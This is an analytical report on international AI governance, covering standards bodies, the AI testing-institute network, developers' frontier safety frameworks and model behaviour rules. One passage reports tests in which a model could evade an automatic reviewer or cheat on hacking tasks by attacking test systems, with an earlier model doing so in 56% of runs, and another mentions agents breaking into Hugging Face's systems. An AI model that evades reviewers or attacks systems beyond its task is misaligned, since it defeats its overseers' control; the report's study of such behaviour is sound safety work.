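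SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers AI management systems. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and how staff can report concerns. The organisation chooses which controls to apply and must justify any it leaves out. An outside certifier such as BSI then checks the arrangements, usually issues a three-year certificate, and returns every year.

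Anthropic, a frontier developer, obtained certification under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. But the standard does not list dangerous capabilities or set a score that a model must reach.

### IEEE, ITU and the European committee

The IEEE, the engineers' society, began with an ethics code and then tried to turn it into standards, the 7000 series. Two versions of the code, *Ethically Aligned Design*, were among the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes how a design team can identify the values of the people a system affects and trace those values into its technical requirements. Other standards in the series deal with bias, privacy and how an autonomous system should fail safely.

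IEEE 7001 comes closest to solving the problem that Jobin and colleagues found with "transparency". It names several groups who need to understand a system, such as its users and accident investigators, and defines transparency levels from zero to five for each. A buyer can then ask for level three for investigators and check whether the product reaches it, though someone still has to decide which level is enough.

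IEEE committees also work differently from ISO's. Individual engineers or companies vote, depending on the project, and a draft normally needs 75% approval. Anyone can read the 7000 series for free, while ISO sells most of its standards. Although IEEE and ISO partly compete, ISO and the IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as a joint standard in 2022. The 7000 series is meant for autonomous and intelligent systems in general and sets no special rules for frontier models.

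ITU's full members are governments, but companies and universities can join its technical work. Its standards, called "recommendations", are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Much of ITU's work on AI concerns communications networks, but it also works with ISO and the IEC on standards for detecting deepfakes and verifying where images and recordings come from.

In Geneva in 2025, ITU launched the *AI Standards Exchange Database*, a shared catalogue with entries from ISO, the IEC, the IEEE, ITU itself and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols. It now covers more than 870 standards and related publications, including drafts and technical reports, so the number of finished standards is smaller.

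CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, run a joint committee called JTC 21, which writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Its standards have the clearest route to legal effect. Once the European Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

The Commission asked in 2023 for standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let six delayed drafts skip the final vote if they passed the main public ballot, aiming to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU decided to postpone many of the high-risk rules to December 2027, partly because the standards meant to make the law workable were late. The postponement gives companies more time to adapt.

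JTC 21 could not reuse ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands. That standard focuses on how an organisation manages risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, so the committee is writing a separate quality management standard. A developer that sells worldwide may end up following both. The Commission's request covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models themselves. For those models, the EU has relied on a code of practice that companies may choose to sign.

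### First attempts at frontier standards

ISO, the IEC and ITU have tried to coordinate. According to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), they issued the Seoul Statement at a summit in South Korea in December 2025. It commits them to building social effects into technical standards, studying how standards affect human rights, bringing in a wider range of participants, and working with companies to train people. These are sensible answers to the complaint that rich companies dominate the committees. But the statement does not merge any committees or give any of them the final say, and none of its four commitments is specific to frontier models.

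A more direct attempt began in the United States in June 2026, when ANSI invited companies, officials, academics and civil-society groups to help write a framework for the whole process of managing the unique risks of frontier AI. INCITS, a committee that ANSI accredits to write information-technology standards, runs the project. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier AI as the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose abilities could contribute to cyberattacks or biological threats.

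INCITS also prepares the American position in SC 42, so a framework that succeeds in the United States could become a proposal to ISO. Other countries might welcome or resent a finished draft. The project has close ties to the industry. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, promoted it at the launch and was due to chair a public session on it in July, with speakers from Microsoft, the University of California, Berkeley, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A standard written without developers would probably be poor because they know the most about these risks, but they also have the most to lose from a strict one.

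OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. If a standard requires a developer to test for dangerous abilities, for example, Appia's specifications could set out what evidence an assessor should ask for. They are also supposed to make that evidence reusable, so that a company that builds an application on another company's model doesn't have to gather it all again.

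Roberts and Ziosi's interviews suggested that AI standards need this kind of detail, so the idea is a good one. However, OpenAI would help write the criteria that assessors use to judge OpenAI. Outsiders can spot a weak requirement more easily when specifications are open, but they cannot make Appia fix it.

### The network of state testing institutes

Governments have built a separate group of experts focused on testing models. In November 2024 several of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

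In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, made the United Kingdom coordinator and dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American institute had removed the same word from its own name six months earlier, and the two decisions were probably related.

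The network published its first list of shared views in February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the results for errors and state how uncertain the results are. They should describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider other languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

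Most of this is ordinary good science, on which ten governments should be expected to agree. More important for regulation, the members agree that a tester must choose whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in expected use, and must design the test accordingly. The British Zero Energy test measured something close to the best a model can do. A report that omitted which of the two was measured could mislead a government that wanted to know what ordinary customers can do with a model.

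The members left five questions open: whether every test needs an explicit account of how an ability could lead to harm, what testers should do first when money is short, how flexible a report template should be, how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it, and how much to publish. Detailed methods help other laboratories check a result, but they can also help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

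Some members have since offered answers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, except for material such as biological or cyber datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. The French institute advises testers to ask first what decision a test will inform and which result would change it. They should then start with tests that need few resources and go further only if these find something. Singapore's institute explains how to build realistic conditions for testing a complete system. Each paper comes from a single institute, so they show where a consensus might form but not that one exists.

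The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) gives guidance on the automated testing of language models, mainly for independent testers. It covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings under which a model produces its answers, the scoring rules, and the records a tester should keep. Laboratories that follow it should be able to compare their results more easily. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are a priority for the next round.

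The institutes have also tested models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Every current member except the United States appears on the list of participants. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, which examined whether agents leak sensitive information, commit fraud or create cybersecurity risks. Such exercises are probably the best preparation for mutual recognition, because each institute learns how the others work before it has to trust their results.

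But the network has no power over developers or its own members. It cannot demand access to a model, and no member has to use its guidance. The members also don't all want the same thing from it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) welcomed the February list as a technical achievement and added that American participation aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China would find it hard to join on those terms, even if it agreed with all eight points.

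### One developer, nine forums

The table compares the bodies and texts described so far.

| Body or text | Members or contributors | Output | Legal force | Coverage of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | 194 states | Ethics recommendation | Not binding | Not specific |
| OECD principles | More than 40 governments | Principles and policy tracking | Not binding | Not specific |
| Dumfries House Principles | People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society | Ten principles | None | Yes, in general terms |
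| ISO/IEC SC 42 | About 40 national bodies with full rights | Standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Indirect, through the developer's management |
| IEEE | Engineers and companies | The 7000 series | Voluntary | Not specific |
| ITU | Governments, with companies and universities | Recommendations and a standards database | Voluntary | Not specific |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national bodies | Standards for the AI Act | Presumption of compliance once the EU lists them | High-risk uses, not the models as such |
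| INCITS project | American companies, officials, academics and others | Risk framework, begun in 2026 | Voluntary | Yes |
| Appia Foundation | Founders include OpenAI | Criteria for assessors | Voluntary | Yes, with infrastructure and applications |
| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Testing guidance and joint exercises | None | Yes |

Only the European committee's work has built-in legal effect, and its current task does not cover frontier models as such. The bodies that deal directly with frontier models can only advise.

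Besides Appia, OpenAI lists eight forums in which it takes part. It participates in SC 42 and a NIST-led AI consortium. It helped found the Frontier Model Forum and a Linux Foundation body for AI agents. It belongs to a coalition on AI security and helps steer another that designs labels showing where a picture or video came from. It also contributes to the IETF and to the FIDO Alliance, which develops ways of logging in without passwords. The list does not include the IEEE, the ITU, or the British and American institutes. The institutes test OpenAI's models under separate partnerships.

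The nine forums overlap less than their number suggests. A standard for logging in has little to do with a label for photographs, and nobody would gain much by having one body handle both. The overlap is mainly among SC 42, the NIST consortium, the Frontier Model Forum and Appia, which all do some work on how developers should assess and manage the risks of advanced AI. The INCITS project is a fifth venue for the same subject. OpenAI can afford to send people to all of them, so it can argue for the same wording in each one. A university department or the standards body of a small country may have to pick one without knowing which text a government will eventually turn into law.

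## How far do the leading developers' own safety and design rules differ?

Leading developers already work under rules they wrote themselves. Many have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and some have also described how they want their models to behave. The frameworks cover many of the same dangers, but they set different thresholds and require different responses when a model reaches them, so two developers could treat the same model quite differently.

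METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. The three that matter most here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

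The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's also include one for cyberattacks. Anthropic's does not, although the company tests its models' ability to carry them out. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for large-scale manipulation of people, and it calls that threshold exploratory. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

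### Help with biological weapons

The table sets out how each company handles a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | "High": gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
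| Higher threshold | Replaces world-leading specialists for a well-funded team developing a novel weapon | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a threat without human help | None |
| Evidence | Tests and a written argument, with no fixed pass mark | Automated tests with indicative scores, then overall judgement | "Early warning" tests and expert assessment |
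| Timing | Before release, plus a risk report every three to six months | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Before a new model's first release; for later versions, after a material gain in ability |
| Safeguards at the main threshold | Filters on conversations, access controls, bug bounties, security against theft | Security during development, and protection against misuse before release | Protection against misuse before release, a written safety case, security against theft |
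| Safeguards at the higher threshold | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None |
| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |

A model's "help" can only be judged against a baseline, and the developers use different ones. OpenAI compares it with the tools people had in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with the best models of 2023. Fixing a date is sensible because, if each model were compared only with the last, many small increases could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

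None of the three companies quantifies the help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's text could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Google DeepMind's wording avoids part of this problem, because expected harm depends on both how many people a model helps and how much it helps each one. But the company still has to estimate expected harm, because nobody can measure it in a laboratory. Google DeepMind also tracks a lower level, for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, and applies lighter safeguards there.

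OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how a company reaches a verdict. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so it gave the model four tests of troubleshooting and set pass marks based on experts' scores. Astra scored 56% on 322 virology questions, far above the pass mark of 31%. It scored 41% on a test about correcting faulty laboratory instructions, below the pass mark of 54%. On a third test, about knowledge that scientists rarely write down, it refused many questions and scored 63%, below the pass mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and the score rose to 90%.

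Astra passed three of the four tests on this basis, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI also ran four tests of biological design and prediction for the Critical threshold, and Astra fell short of the mark on all four.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks and its best tests changed often. It now makes an overall argument, which leaves more room for judgement. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, had crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

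Anthropic reached the same verdict, "with some uncertainty", on the later Mythos 5.1. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the verdict depended mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts tested the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Another company could reach a different verdict from the same sessions.

None of the three frameworks lets an outsider overrule the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations that top management can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic must seek an outside review only if its trustees ask for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public risk report leaves out important information. Google DeepMind describes its arrangements in a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,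 an outside critique, calls that paragraph thin and objects to the reliance on internal judgement.

### One model, different verdicts

Suppose a model enables an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, but cannot replace the expert. The model would be Critical under OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It would not meet Anthropic's higher threshold, because it could not replace a rare specialist. Google DeepMind has no threshold for help to experts, so the model would meet one of its thresholds only if it also helped people with fewer resources. Only OpenAI would have to halt development, though all three companies would probably have some safeguards in place by then, since such a model would presumably help novices too.

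If the model improved until it could replace the specialist, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise governments on the threat, but it has not promised to stop. Mythos 5 may have come close to a real case of this disagreement. If the help it could give well-resourced attackers had been enough for an expert to develop a novel weapon, it would have counted as Critical under OpenAI's wording.

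The practical gap may be smaller than the wording suggests, because OpenAI's one experience with the Critical level delayed parts of its work by weeks but involved no complete halt. The company judged that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It held back some larger training runs for longer, strengthened its monitoring, and restarted the main run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber functions.

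Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. It launched Fable 5, a general-use model, with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. A framework sets only a minimum, and a cautious company can do more than a weak framework requires.

The thresholds for automated AI research are easier to compare because two of them contain numbers. Anthropic's applies if automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A laboratory whose models tripled the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI would also classify a superhuman AI researcher as Critical, whatever the pace.

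The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025), written by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sorts models into zones. Those in the green zone can go into routine use. Past a yellow line, developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and past a red line they should suspend development, deployment or both. When the laboratory tested recent models in 2025, it found none past a red line but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

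The red line in the Chinese framework can stop development, as OpenAI's Critical level can. Google DeepMind's rules on biological misuse, by contrast, let development continue if the company considers the model well enough protected against theft. However, the Chinese framework is a voluntary template, and each developer that adopts it would still judge its own models.

Protection against theft is the only area where the American frameworks share a scale. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Google DeepMind recommends slightly more than level 2 for its biological threshold. Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need roughly level 4 once models can help develop novel weapons, but does not commit to this. Readers can see the gap between these positions even though different thresholds trigger them, but they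 have no such scale for comparing the rules on dangerous knowledge of biology.

### How models should behave

Besides safety frameworks, which govern what a company does with a model, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have written documents about what the model itself should do. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets a few absolute limits and otherwise relies heavily on the model's judgement. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

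The three companies agree on shutdown. Microsoft requires its models to accept it. OpenAI forbids its models from treating their own survival as a goal. Anthropic allows its models to object, but not to lie, sabotage their work or escape in order to keep running. Anthropic reasons that training may have given a model bad values that neither the model nor the company has noticed. People with very different ethical views could accept that argument.

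The developers disagree more over whose ethical judgement counts. If an AI agent doing a company's accounts found signs of fraud, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would want it to contact the police on its own initiative, and both would let it refuse to help. Anthropic would let the agent refuse because the agent considers the work wrong, even if Anthropic gave the order, whereas OpenAI would expect it to refuse because OpenAI's rules forbid helping with crime. The two companies' models might behave differently if a request were legal but harmful in a way that no rule covers. Microsoft's emphasis on human control probably puts it closer to OpenAI.

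Anthropic's approach may work better in unforeseen situations, but it is harder to turn into a standard. An assessor can check whether a model obeyed the right instruction when two conflicted. To check whether the model showed good judgement, the assessor first has to decide what good judgement would have been, and assessors in Beijing and San Francisco may disagree about that.

Microsoft states most plainly that a model must fail a task rather than work around a restriction. Anthropic likewise prefers a model to report that it cannot finish rather than get past a safeguard. OpenAI tells its models to stay within the scope they have agreed with the user. All three positions lead to much the same behaviour, which a laboratory can test for.

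OpenAI has reported results from two tests of its model Astra. In one, an automatic reviewer has just rejected a command, and the model can stop, look for a safer method, try a similar command again, or exploit a weakness to avoid the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures, and reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. In the other, the model faces extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and can cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI had published its Model Spec long before it released Sol, so publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

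### Useful experiments or a race to the bottom?

There is a good case for letting companies differ while nobody knows which rules work. They learn from each other. OpenAI modelled some of its internal reports on Anthropic's and drew on a framework from Meta when it chose which risks to track. They also correct their own mistakes. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026 and has twice revised its threshold for automated research, which it found hard to define. An international committee that had fixed a definition in 2023 might not have amended it yet.

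But an experiment needs comparable results, and each company tests its own models with its own questions and judges the answers against its own threshold. If no disaster happens, nobody can tell whether the strict framework prevented one or the lax framework was good enough.

The companies also set different conditions for taking rivals' weaker safeguards into account. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must announce the change, keep its protection stronger than the rival's, and conclude that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind may consider rivals' weak safeguards when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and its rule does not require it to announce this. At Anthropic, the board and the trustees must approve any decision in which such an argument plays a major role.

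These clauses make sense for each company on its own. If a dangerous capability is already available without safeguards, another model that offers it with safeguards adds little risk. Across the industry, however, the least careful developer can loosen the rules for everyone else. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's slows this down but does not prevent it, since safeguards can be slightly stronger than the rival's and still be very weak.

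Competition has already changed one framework. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not yet happened, so it loosened its promise in anticipation.

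Anthropic has retained some promises that depend on its rivals. It will delay its own work until it meets a high standard if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections. This could lead companies to compete to raise their safety standards, but only if each can see what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply.

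The most detailed scoring of the frameworks supports both sides. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the frameworks do contain ideas worth borrowing, but combining them would still leave large gaps. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or said when it would pause development. The scores apply to the 2025 versions, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten theirs.

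On balance, variety is more useful in methods than in definitions. Companies can keep trying different filters, tests and internal committees, and everyone benefits when one of them works. They learn much less from having three meanings of "help" with a biological weapon. If they shared a baseline year, a description of the novice and a way to count refusals, their results would be easier to compare, and each company could still decide how to respond to them.

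Legislation has not yet closed this gap. California's SB 53 mostly holds large developers to frameworks they wrote themselves. OpenAI (2026) relates its practices to that law and to the European code of practice in a separate document, and Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. A law like SB 53 may even encourage vague promises, because a company can nearly always argue that it has kept risk at an "acceptable" level, but would find it hard to deny passing a precise score at which it had promised to stop.

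## Would one international body work better than many?

A single international body would probably do better than many at defining terms and vouching for testers, where national differences mostly add cost. It could, for example, write a shared definition of what counts as "help" with a biological weapon, which developers now lack. The case for having the same body also run the tests, punish developers and share out access to models is much weaker.

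Most later work on this question starts from *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which examines how older international arrangements fared. The paper defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. Of the six considerations the paper weighs, political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules count against it. The other two, forum shopping and policy coordination, could go either way.

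### Power and cost

A central body has more influence over governments and other organisations. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. (An environmentalist might not count this in its favour.)

Without a central authority, two sets of rules can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be a serious problem for the climate. No organisation had authority over both problems, and governments took almost three decades to agree to phase down the new chemicals. Something similar could happen with AI if one body made developers publish more about their models while another tried to keep dangerous methods secret.

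Separate bodies also cost more. Each environmental treaty has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer countries struggle to keep up. AI bodies must also compete for the same small pool of machine-learning experts.

Suppose six developers each release one model, and ten countries each require their own test of every model, for a total of 60 tests. Under mutual recognition, each model would need only one test, so the total would fall to six. But the countries would first need some reason to trust each other's laboratories.

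| Illustration: six models, ten countries | Assessments per round of releases | Work needed to establish trust |
|---|---|---|
| Separate national tests | 60 | None |
| Mutual recognition, agreed in pairs | 6 | 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2) |
| Mutual recognition through one accreditation body | 6 | 10 laboratory inspections |
| One central laboratory | 6 | 1 laboratory inspection |

An accreditation body would save as many assessments as a central laboratory, and the countries could keep their own testers. They could require two laboratories to test every model, which would take 12 assessments instead of 60, and the second laboratory might catch a mistake like the misconfigured router in Britain's Zero Energy test. The example assumes that all ten countries want to measure the same thing, which is reasonable for hacking skill but not for fairness or for how a model behaves in a country's own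 languages.

### Slow to build and hard to change

Central institutions often take years to set up. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and waited another eight for it to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The Uruguay round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties.

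The tariff figures are better evidence that large groups are slow than that central bodies are slow, because both negotiations took place under the same trade agreement. The later one also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. But an AI body open to every country would be a large group too. Cihon and colleagues add that agreement on a new technology is harder when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments; both are true of frontier AI.

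A central body may also be brittle once it exists. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies undue influence over its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Lobbyists may also find one organisation easier to influence than several. Governments might lose interest in better proposals if a flagship AI body failed in public, and a body that survived but achieved little could hinder those proposals.

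### Breadth against depth

An international agreement can usually have many members or strict rules, but not both. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. This weakened the agreement for every country, and the United States has since left it twice.

Current AI institutions fit this pattern fairly well. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) scores 15 international AI bodies and texts from 0 to 1 on how open their membership is, and gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. UNESCO's Recommendation and the UN's new AI process are open to every state and have three of these five features, slightly above the average, so a universal body can have staff and money. But the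 only two legally binding texts in the set, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, score 0.33 and 0.40 for openness. Limited membership doesn't guarantee binding rules, however, since the statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies also scores 0.40 and isn't binding.

One option is to start with China, the EU and the United States. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, point out that so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI that agreement among these three may be enough to reduce the main risks. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) calls uniform global standards with binding enforcement unrealistic while countries distrust each other, and proposes starting with domestic schemes, agreements between two countries, or groups of laboratories.

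A small club might not be enough for long. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more countries and companies could build one. They also warn that a club may find it harder to recruit outsiders later because they had no part in writing the rules.

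### Forum shopping and the race to the bottom

When several bodies cover the same subject, governments and companies can choose the one that suits them best. For example, developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development body to deal with intellectual property in trade, but rich countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, and largely got their way.

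Forum shopping can also help when negotiations stall. Campaigners and sympathetic governments, frustrated with UN talks, moved to a new forum and produced the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Cihon and colleagues conclude that forum shopping may help or harm AI governance, depending on the circumstances. Roberts and colleagues think companies can already choose among forums for technical standards, because the work of ISO, the IEC, the IEEE and the ITU overlaps.

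Developers might also choose countries with looser rules. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) warns of a race to the bottom, in which governments compete for AI companies and neglect the risks. Most safety rules for frontier models need enforcement because they mainly protect people outside the company, and each company would prefer that only its rivals complied.

Another made-up example shows when lax rules attract developers and when they don't. Two countries, A and B, each have an AI industry worth 4 points. If a country has lax rules, unsafe models cause 2 points of harm in both countries, because accidents and attacks cross borders. In the first case, developers can move to the lax country and still sell everywhere, so 3 points of industry move there. In the second case, a strict country applies its rules to every model sold there, and developers cannot afford to lose its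 customers or to build separate versions.

| Illustration: points for A, then B | Developers can move and still sell everywhere | Strict country controls access to its market |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A strict, B lax | −1, 5 | 4, 4 |
| A lax, B strict | 5, −1 | 4, 4 |
| Both lax | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first case, each country does better with lax rules whatever the other does, so both choose them and end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and an international agreement could help both countries escape it. In the second case, a country gains nothing from lax rules, because developers follow the strict ones everywhere.

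*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* discusses the conditions behind the second case, which help explain why companies outside Europe often follow EU rules. Producers must find it hard to take their business elsewhere, and the product must be hard to make in different versions. If developers could sell a less safe version in B, both countries would score 2. B would still gain no industry, but A would suffer from B's rules.

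So a large market can sometimes prevent a race to the bottom without an international body. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, passed a frontier AI law even though developers could move elsewhere, but the law mostly requires disclosure, which gives them little reason to leave. But market rules take effect when a company sells a model, so they may not cover one it uses only internally, for example to automate its own research. Most countries are also too small to impose conditions alone. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse AI from places that an international body has not certified, much as they refuse flights from places without the UN aviation agency's approval. This would give small countries some of the leverage of large ones.

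Cihon thought existing standards bodies could do much of this work. He had some evidence that companies will pay to protect others. By 2017, ISO's environmental management standard had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certifying one facility could cost more than $100,000. Companies sought certification partly for their reputation with regulators. But Cihon acknowledged that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems, and he doubted that a safety standard for basic AI research would emerge without a deliberate effort. He also complained that the leading AI laboratories were absent from standards work, though OpenAI, at least, now takes part.

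### Coordination without a centre

Separate organisations sometimes coordinate by themselves. Several have tried to reduce greenhouse gas emissions in their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate conference. Trade rules also converged, but it took decades for a patchwork of agreements to grow into the WTO.

Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen this kind of network than build a central body. They want existing organisations to share information, agree on who does what, and work towards common goals set by experts. Their model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when governments stopped relying on a single global agreement and encouraged cities and companies to act as well. The precedent is awkward because global emissions are higher now than in 2009, though they might have risen even faster if governments had tried for another global agreement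 and failed.

Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes how separate rules can fit together without becoming identical. For example, the reporting framework from the G7's Hiroshima process can connect to the AI Act's transparency requirements. Such links could save a company from reporting the same facts twice, but they don't help when two authorities read the same report and disagree about whether the model is safe.

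Cihon and colleagues conclude that an institution's design matters more than whether it is centralized. A well-designed body that handles a manageable set of related issues could be useful, but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A body with a vague remit over all of AI, or with rules that are hard to revise, would fail their test whatever its membership. They also suggest that geopolitics may be the real problem. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American backing from the start, and may owe their power more to that than to their structure.

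### Four institutions instead of one

Ho and colleagues sort the work into four possible institutions, each with its own precedents and difficulties.

| Institution | Job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about opportunities and risks | The UN climate panel | Little existing research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The UN aviation agency; the Financial Action Task Force | Fast-changing risks; persuading countries to join |
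| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Spreading dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Do large-scale research on making AI safe | The physics laboratory CERN | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from developers |

They think some of the four could merge. For instance, a commission that summarises research would go naturally with a project that does research. They don't argue directly that science and enforcement belong in different organisations, but they do want a "clear buffer" between the experts on a scientific commission and policymakers with political interests. That buffer is hard to maintain if the experts' employer also imposes penalties.

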